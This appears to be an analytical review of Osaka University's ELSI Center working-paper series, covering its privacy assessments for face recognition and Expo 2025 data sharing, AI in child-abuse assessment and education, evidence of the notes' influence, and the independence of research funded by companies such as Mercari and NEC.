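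Kishimoto and colleagues describe the center as a third party, which somewhat overstates its independence. The center is part of the university and had developed the assessment method in joint research with NEC, the supplier. The second author, Takanori Tanaka, was on secondment from NEC from May 2023 to March 2025. The note discloses this on its first page and adds that Tanaka took part on the center's behalf and had no direct connection with the NEC department that supplied the technology.

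The assessment also came late, because the university had announced the system before the center knew of it. None of the 13 risks directly concerns whether the doors needed face recognition at all, which is the first question in the guide the center had written with NEC.

### No. 65: adding benefits at Expo 2025

The world's fair in Osaka ran from 13 April to 13 October 2025. Its organizer, the Japan Association for the 2025 World Exposition, wanted the companies that served visitors to share data about them, if the visitors agreed. It appointed a panel of seven experts to work out rules, which first met in March 2022. Kishimoto, a member of the panel, describes the work in No. 65, *"VPIA" as an Attempt at Responsible Data Use at the Osaka-Kansai Expo* (Kishimoto, 2025). The association's staff helped to check the facts.

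Kishimoto saw two faults in ordinary privacy impact assessments. A thorough report is as long and difficult as a privacy policy, and in an earlier survey 70% of people who did not work with data said they did not check privacy policies. The report also leaves out the benefits, although people will accept some risk for a large benefit and have no reason to accept even a small risk without any benefit.

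The panel therefore designed a "Value and Privacy Impact Assessment" (VPIA). Members had objected that an earlier proposed name, "Value Impact Assessment", might look like an attempt to hide the risks. Each company assessed its own service and reported what visitors would gain, what data it collected and why, and what could go wrong. Five reviewers, known as the VPIA Community, then rated each report on six points. The association put a scales icon with a link to the results on the screen where visitors agreed to share their data.

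The reviewers rated whether they could understand the report, not how safe a service was. They chose between "fully", "mostly" and "not in some places". Under an earlier draft of the scale, they would have rated whether the company had done enough. The organizers changed it because they did not want a rating to look like a seal of approval.

But Kishimoto also lists among the scheme's achievements that visitors could use the reviewers' ratings to decide whether to agree, without reading the report. These two aims do not fit together well, because the ratings showed only that five people had understood the report, which is not much help in deciding whether to hand over data. A clear report on a risky service would have scored well. At a workshop in July 2022, students at Osaka University had said that it was important to see who had judged a use of data to be safe, but under the final scheme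 only the company made that judgment.

By May 2025 the Expo had 32 systems for sharing data. Ten services passed on information tied to a visitor's Expo account, and eight of them had gone through a VPIA. The panel had set out to solve the problem of explanations being too long to read. Of the more than 1,000 comments that arrived in the first month, many praised the explanations as clear, but others complained that they were too long.

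The Expo was too short for a formal second assessment, so the panel's secretariat reviewed the eight reports itself in August. Most of its points were about benefits:

- The report on the Expo's visitor app listed few benefits, but the organizers had also used the data to rethink evening tickets and to study crowding.
- Face recognition for season-ticket holders may have reduced fraud, which helped everyone.
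- Staff had trouble operating payment by face, so the service was worth less than the report suggested.
- In a rewards program, each member gained less as more people joined.
- Some services carried so little risk that they may not have needed a VPIA.

None of the points Kishimoto lists concerns a privacy risk that the reports had missed. This could be because the companies had been thorough, or because a quick review by the organizers was unlikely to find missed risks. The reviewers thought benefits were hard to predict and suggested a new assessment about every two months.

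The scheme changed what visitors could find out before they agreed, but it did not prevent a row over the Expo's general privacy policy. Kishimoto included the policy among the public's complaints in a January 2026 talk, *The Osaka-Kansai Expo as a "Laboratory for Future Society"*, and argued that the data scheme should be one of the fair's "soft legacies".

### No. 63: a guide to personal data

No. 63, *A Practical Guide to Personal Data Utilization in the AI Era* (Tsujimura, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2025), draws on six years of trials at Osaka University with data about people's health and daily lives. The project team had hoped to sell the data and share the profit with the people who supplied it, but found that this would not pay. The guide recommends an impact assessment before a service starts and, once it is running, a form of consent in which people agree to a broad range of uses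 at the start and can refuse any particular one later. It compares this form of consent to ordering school lunch for every day and using an app to cancel single days.

About 90% of 29 participants preferred this to a new request each time. Tsujimura and colleagues acknowledge that these people had already volunteered for the university's research and probably trusted it. The guide also cites No. 39 for the statement that Western countries have had formal privacy impact assessments since the 1990s, but the earliest rules and handbooks in No. 39 date from 2002.

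### No. 60: AI for judging child abuse

*A Look Back at Media Coverage of AI for Child Abuse Assessment* (Kishimoto and Kudo, 2025) discusses how the press covered two government systems, one in Mie Prefecture and one at the national Children and Families Agency. The note was published in September 2025 and starts from news reports of that March.

Mie's system developed from paper checklists. After two fatal cases in 2012, the prefecture drew up six criteria for an emergency visit and 15 for taking a child into temporary custody, such as bruises above the neck or a sudden loss of contact with the family. It has used them since 2014. According to Mie Prefecture's slides, *On Introducing a Child Abuse Support System Using AI*, the checklists produced about 6,000 records, and children taken into custody were less likely to be reported again.

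AIST, a national research institute, then developed the AI, and the prefecture began a trial in June 2019. Staff entered details of a case on a tablet, and the software predicted, among other things, how much danger the child was in. The aim was to save time. According to Keguan Japan's *AI-Based Support System for Responding to Child Abuse* (2019), the number of abuse cases reaching Japan's child guidance centers had risen about twelvefold since 1999, while the number of caseworkers had risen only 2.6-fold.

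The national agency's tool was also meant to help officials decide whether to remove a child from home. *Japan postpones deploying AI tool to detect child abuse* (Sakamaki, March 2025) reported that the agency had delayed the tool because it was wrong in about 60% of test cases. The agency still wanted to use AI to reduce paperwork.

That error rate is high enough to justify the delay, but it does not show whether the tool missed children in danger or flagged children who were safe. Mie treats these errors very differently. Under its policy, staff accept that they will sometimes take a child into custody needlessly, because the alternative is that a child dies while officials wait to be certain. The case also shows a limit of the center's own method, since a workshop can identify wrong predictions as a risk, but only testing can show that they happen more often than not.

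### Education

Notes Nos. 31 and 57 are collections of cases about technology in education. No. 57, by Kaito Wakabayashi and Kishimoto, has examples of generative AI from Japan and abroad. Wakabayashi also took part in two sets of interviews, one about how other countries deal with educational technology that uses pupils' data (No. 47) and one with high school students about social media (No. 53). No. 62 is about university admissions, and the center has also funded a project on using AI in admissions.

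The work on pupils' data is part of a publicly funded project with several other universities. In June 2024 the team ran a stall about the school of the future at a public event near Osaka. About 660 people came, and children filled in more than 100 sticky notes.

The center's director, Kishimoto, gives the fullest statement of its thinking on the subject in an English article, *Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2025). Kishimoto argues that generative AI increases both the risks and the benefits because students use it themselves, whereas earlier systems analyzed them, for instance from their test results. Some of the risks are the same as in the 2023 surveys, including bias, false answers, loss of privacy and breach of copyright. Others concern what teaching, learning and schools are for.

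Kishimoto proposes that education authorities influence AI companies through purchasing guidelines and public pledges, that schools and universities write their own policies, and that teachers and students learn more about AI. The purchasing guidelines seem the most promising, because a large buyer can reject products that do not meet its conditions, while a single school has little influence over how a company trains its model.

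### The notes of 2026

In No. 43, about ten researchers imagined what students and visitors might mind. No. 67, *Design of a Q-sort method for evaluating people's values* (Yamamoto, Kogetsu and colleagues, 2026), sets out a way to ask people directly, here about the introduction of AI into healthcare. In a Q-sort, each participant arranges statements on a grid that runs from strongest disagreement to strongest agreement. The grid has room for only a few statements at either end, so participants have to decide what matters most to them. Researchers then look for groups of people who arranged the statements in similar ways. The method is good at revealing which outlooks exist, including unusual ones, but it does not show how many people in the population hold each.

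The series had reached No. 70 by 29 May 2026. Kudo returned to child protection and the press in that note, *Issues Around Consulting AI, Reports to the Authorities and News Coverage* (2026). It follows an incident that began when someone consulted a chatbot. Soon a child guidance center had reported the matter to the police, the media had covered it as a crime story, and people were posting abuse online. Kudo accepts that chatbots can usefully direct people affected by domestic violence or child abuse to help, but wants the rules changed to keep those who ask for advice safe.

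## Who has read, cited and used the publications

There are four kinds of evidence for the notes' influence, and some are stronger than others. A citation shows that somebody used a note, while press coverage shows only that a journalist noticed it. A seat on an advisory committee shows that officials value the author, who may or may not draw on the notes there. A company's use of a guide it helped to write is weak evidence that anyone else would want it.

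### Readers and press

The university's repository counts accesses to each note. By February 2026, Katirai and colleagues' No. 26, the first survey of generative AI, had about 13,600, nearly five times as many as its sequel, Kishimoto and colleagues' No. 30. Two later notes allow a comparison: Kishimoto and colleagues' No. 43, on the university's face-recognition locks, and Wakabayashi and Kishimoto's No. 57, *Japanese and Foreign Cases on Introducing Generative AI into Education* (2025).

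| Note | Online since | Accesses | Date of count | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 26 | 12 April 2023 | 13,607 | 7 February 2026 | about 400 |
| No. 30 | 4 September 2023 | 2,811 | 19 February 2026 | about 95 |
| No. 43 | 10 June 2024 | 1,851 | 29 August 2025 | about 125 |
| No. 57 | 9 September 2025 | 347 | 7 December 2025 | about 120 |

The averages are probably biased toward the newer notes, since interest in a paper tends to fade. No. 26 is the oldest of the four, but its average is still far higher than those of the others. It came out when ChatGPT was new, and the center issued a press release for it but not for No. 30.

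These counts do not show who the visitors were, whether they read the note or what they did with it. One person may account for several visits, and some may come from automated programs. The repository counts views of the file itself separately, and No. 43 had only 805, fewer than half its number of accesses. But the repository's figures leave out anyone who downloads the notes from the center's own website.

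The press release for No. 26 went out on 18 April 2023. Five days later the *Asahi Shimbun*, one of Japan's main national newspapers, ran an article headed "ChatGPT's rapid spread 'a practice exercise for new technology': Osaka University sorts out issues". The ELSI Center's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) lists the article without mentioning the note, but No. 26 almost certainly prompted the article, given its timing and headline.

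Most of the center's other press coverage is about its people and does not show that anyone has read an ELSI NOTE. In fiscal 2022 the center counted at least 12 newspaper and web articles with comments from its members or similar material. The count was at least 37 in fiscal 2023 and at least 54 in fiscal 2024, when it also included radio. Journalists asked Yusuke Nagato about the overuse of consent forms, Ryota Akasaka about humanoid robots in China, and Fumiko Kudo about Australia's ban on social media for children.

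### Citations by a government agency

The best evidence that policymakers have used the series comes from the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a public body that funds research and has its own think tank. In 2024 the think tank published a survey of computing research, the *Panoramic Report on Research and Development*, whose chapter on AI in society lists 18 issues that generative AI had raised or made worse. A footnote lists three of the sources used "in identifying the issues": OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, ELSI NOTE No. 26 and Stanford University's *AI Index 2023*.

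The list has much in common with No. 26, but JST's writers arranged it differently. They separated problems that arise while developers build a model from deliberate misuse, accidental misuse and wider effects on society, and added a last group for the risks of future AI. They also included material No. 26 could not have covered, such as an April 2023 news story about ChatGPT falsely naming a law professor as a harasser. So they used the note as one of several guides to the subject. The chapter is background for people who plan research, and the citation does not connect No. 26 with any law or official guideline.

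JST had cited the series earlier, in June 2021, when its think tank published *ELSI Explained for Natural Scientists*, 13 short lessons written mainly for researchers in Moonshot, a government program for ambitious, long-term projects. The fourth lesson lists No. 1, on molecular robots, as further reading. The sixth explains why obeying the law is not enough, using the COVID-19 contact app as an example. It says No. 4 "might be called a guide" for both developers and users.

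The lesson describes the app's problem as low uptake. It does not mention the Android fault, which was public by then and would have better shown the value of No. 4.

JST also borrowed Kishimoto's way of separating the ethical, legal and social parts of ELSI, along with a diagram. It took these from an article that Kishimoto and Heechul Ju wrote for a website of the advertising company Dentsu, not from an ELSI NOTE.

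JST's staff, however, had good reason to know the series already. JST has funded the center's work on emerging technologies and on pupils' data, and a center project on remotely operated avatars is part of Moonshot.

Searches by note number and title in documents of the National Diet Library, the privacy commission and the government's 2020 expert panel on the contact app found no citations. Kishimoto describes No. 3 as an "unofficial sequel" to one of the Library's reports. No. 4 dealt with the app the panel was reviewing, and Kishimoto and Kudo published its second version between the panel's meetings on 9 and 17 May 2020. Members may have read it without citing it.

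Officials have also dealt directly with the center's researchers. Besides serving on the Expo's data panel, Kishimoto became an expert adviser in fiscal 2024 to a project on physical conditioning under a Sports Agency program. In October 2024, 12 people from the Tokyo support center of the Global Partnership on AI, an international body, came to discuss working together. Such contacts may well matter more than citations, but there is no record of which ideas officials took from them.

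### Smaller cases

The outside researcher who made the fullest use of No. 26 is Shoko Hara of the Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research, a private think tank. Hara's slides, *Using Generative AI as Part of Digital Transformation, and ELSI*, take their overview of the issues almost entirely from the note. Five of the 18 slides go through its contents, from the three older questions about AI to the reactions of regulators. Hara adds that image generators pose some problems of their own and that the law urgently needs updating. The slides then turn to English teaching and end with Hara's own argument that people need a grounding in philosophy, literature and aesthetics to recognize what a machine's output may be drawing on.

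Kishimoto, who co-wrote No. 4, used it in a September 2020 presentation at an event for patients and the public about regenerative medicine. Kishimoto graded the government's response to the note's ten perspectives and three recommendations, giving three circles (good), six triangles (partial) and four crosses. Kishimoto then applied the lessons to new medical treatments, arguing, for example, that developers should say what a treatment cannot do and consider what is lost by not using it as well as the risk of using it.

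In April 2022 the Kansai Association of Corporate Executives, a business group, published a proposal for new businesses that would improve people's well-being. The ELSI Center lists the proposal and a textbook on personal data among publications that mention the center or its work, but does not say that either cites an ELSI NOTE.

Osaka University has used the publications itself. On 17 April 2023, five days after No. 26 appeared, it issued a policy on generative AI for students and staff, which the center helped to write. At an event that September, Yu Urata, who works on teaching support at the university, showed colleagues a five-point ChatGPT summary of the policy. Four points covered the technology's usefulness, false information, data safety and the need for students to think for themselves, and the fifth was that the ELSI Center was studying the ethical and legal issues. Kishimoto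 spoke at the same event on global policy, the subject of No. 30.

The center's teaching material has reached some people who might never read a working paper. Its online course on ELSI and data for businesspeople had 1,470 registrants in the winter of 2022–23, of whom 342 finished. An industrial technology center in Tottori Prefecture later used the videos for training. According to the center's news page, in 2022 the subway operator Osaka Metro used its website to describe study groups and training with the center.

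### Research for companies

The ELSI Center had worked for nine companies on ten projects by March 2025, according to its annual report for fiscal 2024. The nine include the research laboratory of NHK, the public broadcaster.

| Company | Subject | Start | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dentsu | Data businesses | January 2021 | Journal article, workshops |
| Mercari | Research ethics, quantum technology, AI principles and other subjects | April 2021 | Nos. 18, 24, 29, 36, 40 and 55; journal articles |
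| Ricoh | Digital services that involve people | May 2022 | Talks and staff training |
| NEC | Face recognition | July 2022 | Guide and risk assessment method |
| NHK | Responsible media research | September 2022 | Work on a handbook |
| Kumonos | Virtual spaces made from 3D scans | August 2023 | No. 44, a guideline and a guidebook |
| PwC Consulting | Quantum technology | September 2023 | Nos. 38, 41, 45 and 48 |
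| PwC Consulting | New food technology | April 2024 | No. 50 |
| Mitsubishi Electric | Risks of generative AI | May 2024 | A talk at the center's forum |
| NTT | Business risk assessment | July 2024 | Conference papers |

At least 12 of the first 67 notes therefore came from work with companies. Half of those 12 are about quantum technology, and they include interviews with university students, reviews of research and policy, and the translation of the British report. Mercari has its own quantum research team, and PwC advises other businesses.

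The Dentsu project has also reached companies outside the contracts. The center ran workshops at the staffing company Persol Tempstaff in 2023 and 2024 and was reviewing AI ethics guidelines for a related company, Persol Career.

### Mercari

R4D, the research arm of the second-hand marketplace Mercari, has worked with the center since September 2020.

The best-documented case is No. 36, on the pay gap between men and women at Mercari. In 2021 women in Japan earned 75.2 yen for every 100 yen men earned, and since 2022 companies with more than 300 employees have had to publish their own gap. Mercari R4D's *New ELSI Note Released* explains that Mercari went further and compared men and women with the same grade, type of job, age and length of service. These factors left a gap of 7% unexplained, which the company cut to 2.5% by adjusting salaries.

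Mercari made the correction that narrowed the gap before the center became involved in the study. In November 2023 the center held a workshop with the company's analysts and outside experts in economics and data science, and No. 36 is based on that workshop. It gives other companies details of the method, which people had been asking about on social media.

The authors' own comments also show the limits of the figures. Takehiko Hayashi of the National Institute for Environmental Studies observed that because the model explained salaries using details from the company's salary table, such as grade, it was almost bound to fit and left few possible causes for an unexplained gap. Kishimoto pointed out that the explained part of a gap also has social and cultural causes. If a company promotes fewer women, for instance, comparing pay within each grade will miss the effect on their pay. The fall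 from 7% to 2.5% is a real improvement, but it does not measure the remaining gap between men's and women's average pay.

No. 40, from April 2024, describes a new application form for ethics reviews of R4D's research. Its title includes "Go Bold", one of Mercari's slogans, and its first author, Mari Inoue, works at R4D. The form is one of the clearest cases of practical use because it can make researchers consider ethical questions every time they propose a project, though its effect depends on whether reviewers ever send a project back.

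Amelia Katirai and Nagato then wrote about the collaboration itself in "Addressing trade-offs in co-designing principles for ethical AI", published in the journal *AI and Ethics* in May 2024. The article discusses the compromises university researchers and a company make when they write AI principles together.

In January 2025 Osaka University announced that it would open a joint laboratory with R4D inside the center on 1 July. The university already had 24 such laboratories with companies, but this was the first in the humanities and social sciences. It gives the center a more permanent partnership than a one- or two-year contract would, and also makes the center more dependent on R4D.

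### NEC

NEC sells face recognition, so it has a direct interest in whether the public accepts the technology. At the center's forum in February 2023, attended by 33 people in person and about 100 online, NEC (2023) presented the risks as it saw them: psychological resistance, invasion of privacy, human rights violations, bias, and leaks or misuse of data. It also promoted the benefits, citing a trial with climbers on Mount Fuji in which face recognition cut the time for a health check from 1–4 minutes to 10–20 seconds and 95% of respondents felt safer about infection than before.

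The joint research produced a guide to the proper use of face recognition, built around ten perspectives like those in No. 4, and a risk assessment method. The center and NEC announced both in May 2024 and said NEC had begun in April to test them in its face-recognition business. By then the center had already applied the method to the university's doors.

NEC had already published a statement of principles with seven headings, from fairness to dialogue. A test inside the business is a more serious commitment. But the center's annual report for the year of the test records only that it began, and mentions no product that NEC changed or customer it turned down. The report lists the project as ending in March 2025, while noting plans to continue the work with Dentsu, Mercari, Ricoh and PwC.

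### Independence

Working with companies helps this kind of research. Outsiders could not have studied Mercari's salaries without its data, and RRI depends on access to the developers. But the center needs its partners' money and cooperation, and the notes apparently are not peer-reviewed. The annual reports for fiscal 2022 to 2024 do not state how much each company pays or whether it can ask for changes to a note before publication.

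Company staff also write some of the publications. A conference paper on the proper use of face recognition (Tanaka et al., 2023) has two authors from NEC and nine from Osaka University. One of the nine is Tanaka, the researcher on secondment from NEC, so the company's share of the work was larger than the listed affiliations indicate.

The workshop behind No. 36 shows how the center tries to balance the two sides. Kudo told participants to expect pointed questions and answer them honestly, as an independent review requires. But Kudo also asked them to "strike a tone that will expand these burgeoning and progressive initiatives". That is understandable if the aim is to get other companies to publish their pay gaps, but it also means Kudo was asking the experts to be encouraging from the start. Mercari later featured Kudo in a video on its YouTube channel about the company's efforts.

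The risk differs from note to note. Readers can check the sources of a literature review on quantum technology, and neither Mercari nor PwC has an obvious stake in its conclusions. No. 29 is less independent because it consists of interviews with Mercari's own quantum researchers. Only three of its 23 topics are listed as concerns, although some of the others also deal with problems. In Mercari R4D's account of the note, two of those researchers explain that they want to deal with problems early so that people can accept the technology, whereas critics might start by asking whether people should accept it.

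No. 55 comes closest to a partner's commercial interests. Kudo, Nagato and Kishimoto compared how Nintendo sold its Switch 2 games console in Japan, where it held a lottery for advance orders, and in the United States, where orders were first come, first served. They considered five explanations for the difference, including fairness and fan culture, and discussed measures against people who buy consoles to resell them. Mercari's business is resale, and Mercari R4D disclosed when announcing the note that it came out of joint research with the center, where all three authors work. Kudo says that the idea came from a podcast and calls the work preliminary. There is no sign that Mercari influenced the findings, but a study of resale rules would be more convincing if a resale company had not helped to pay for it.
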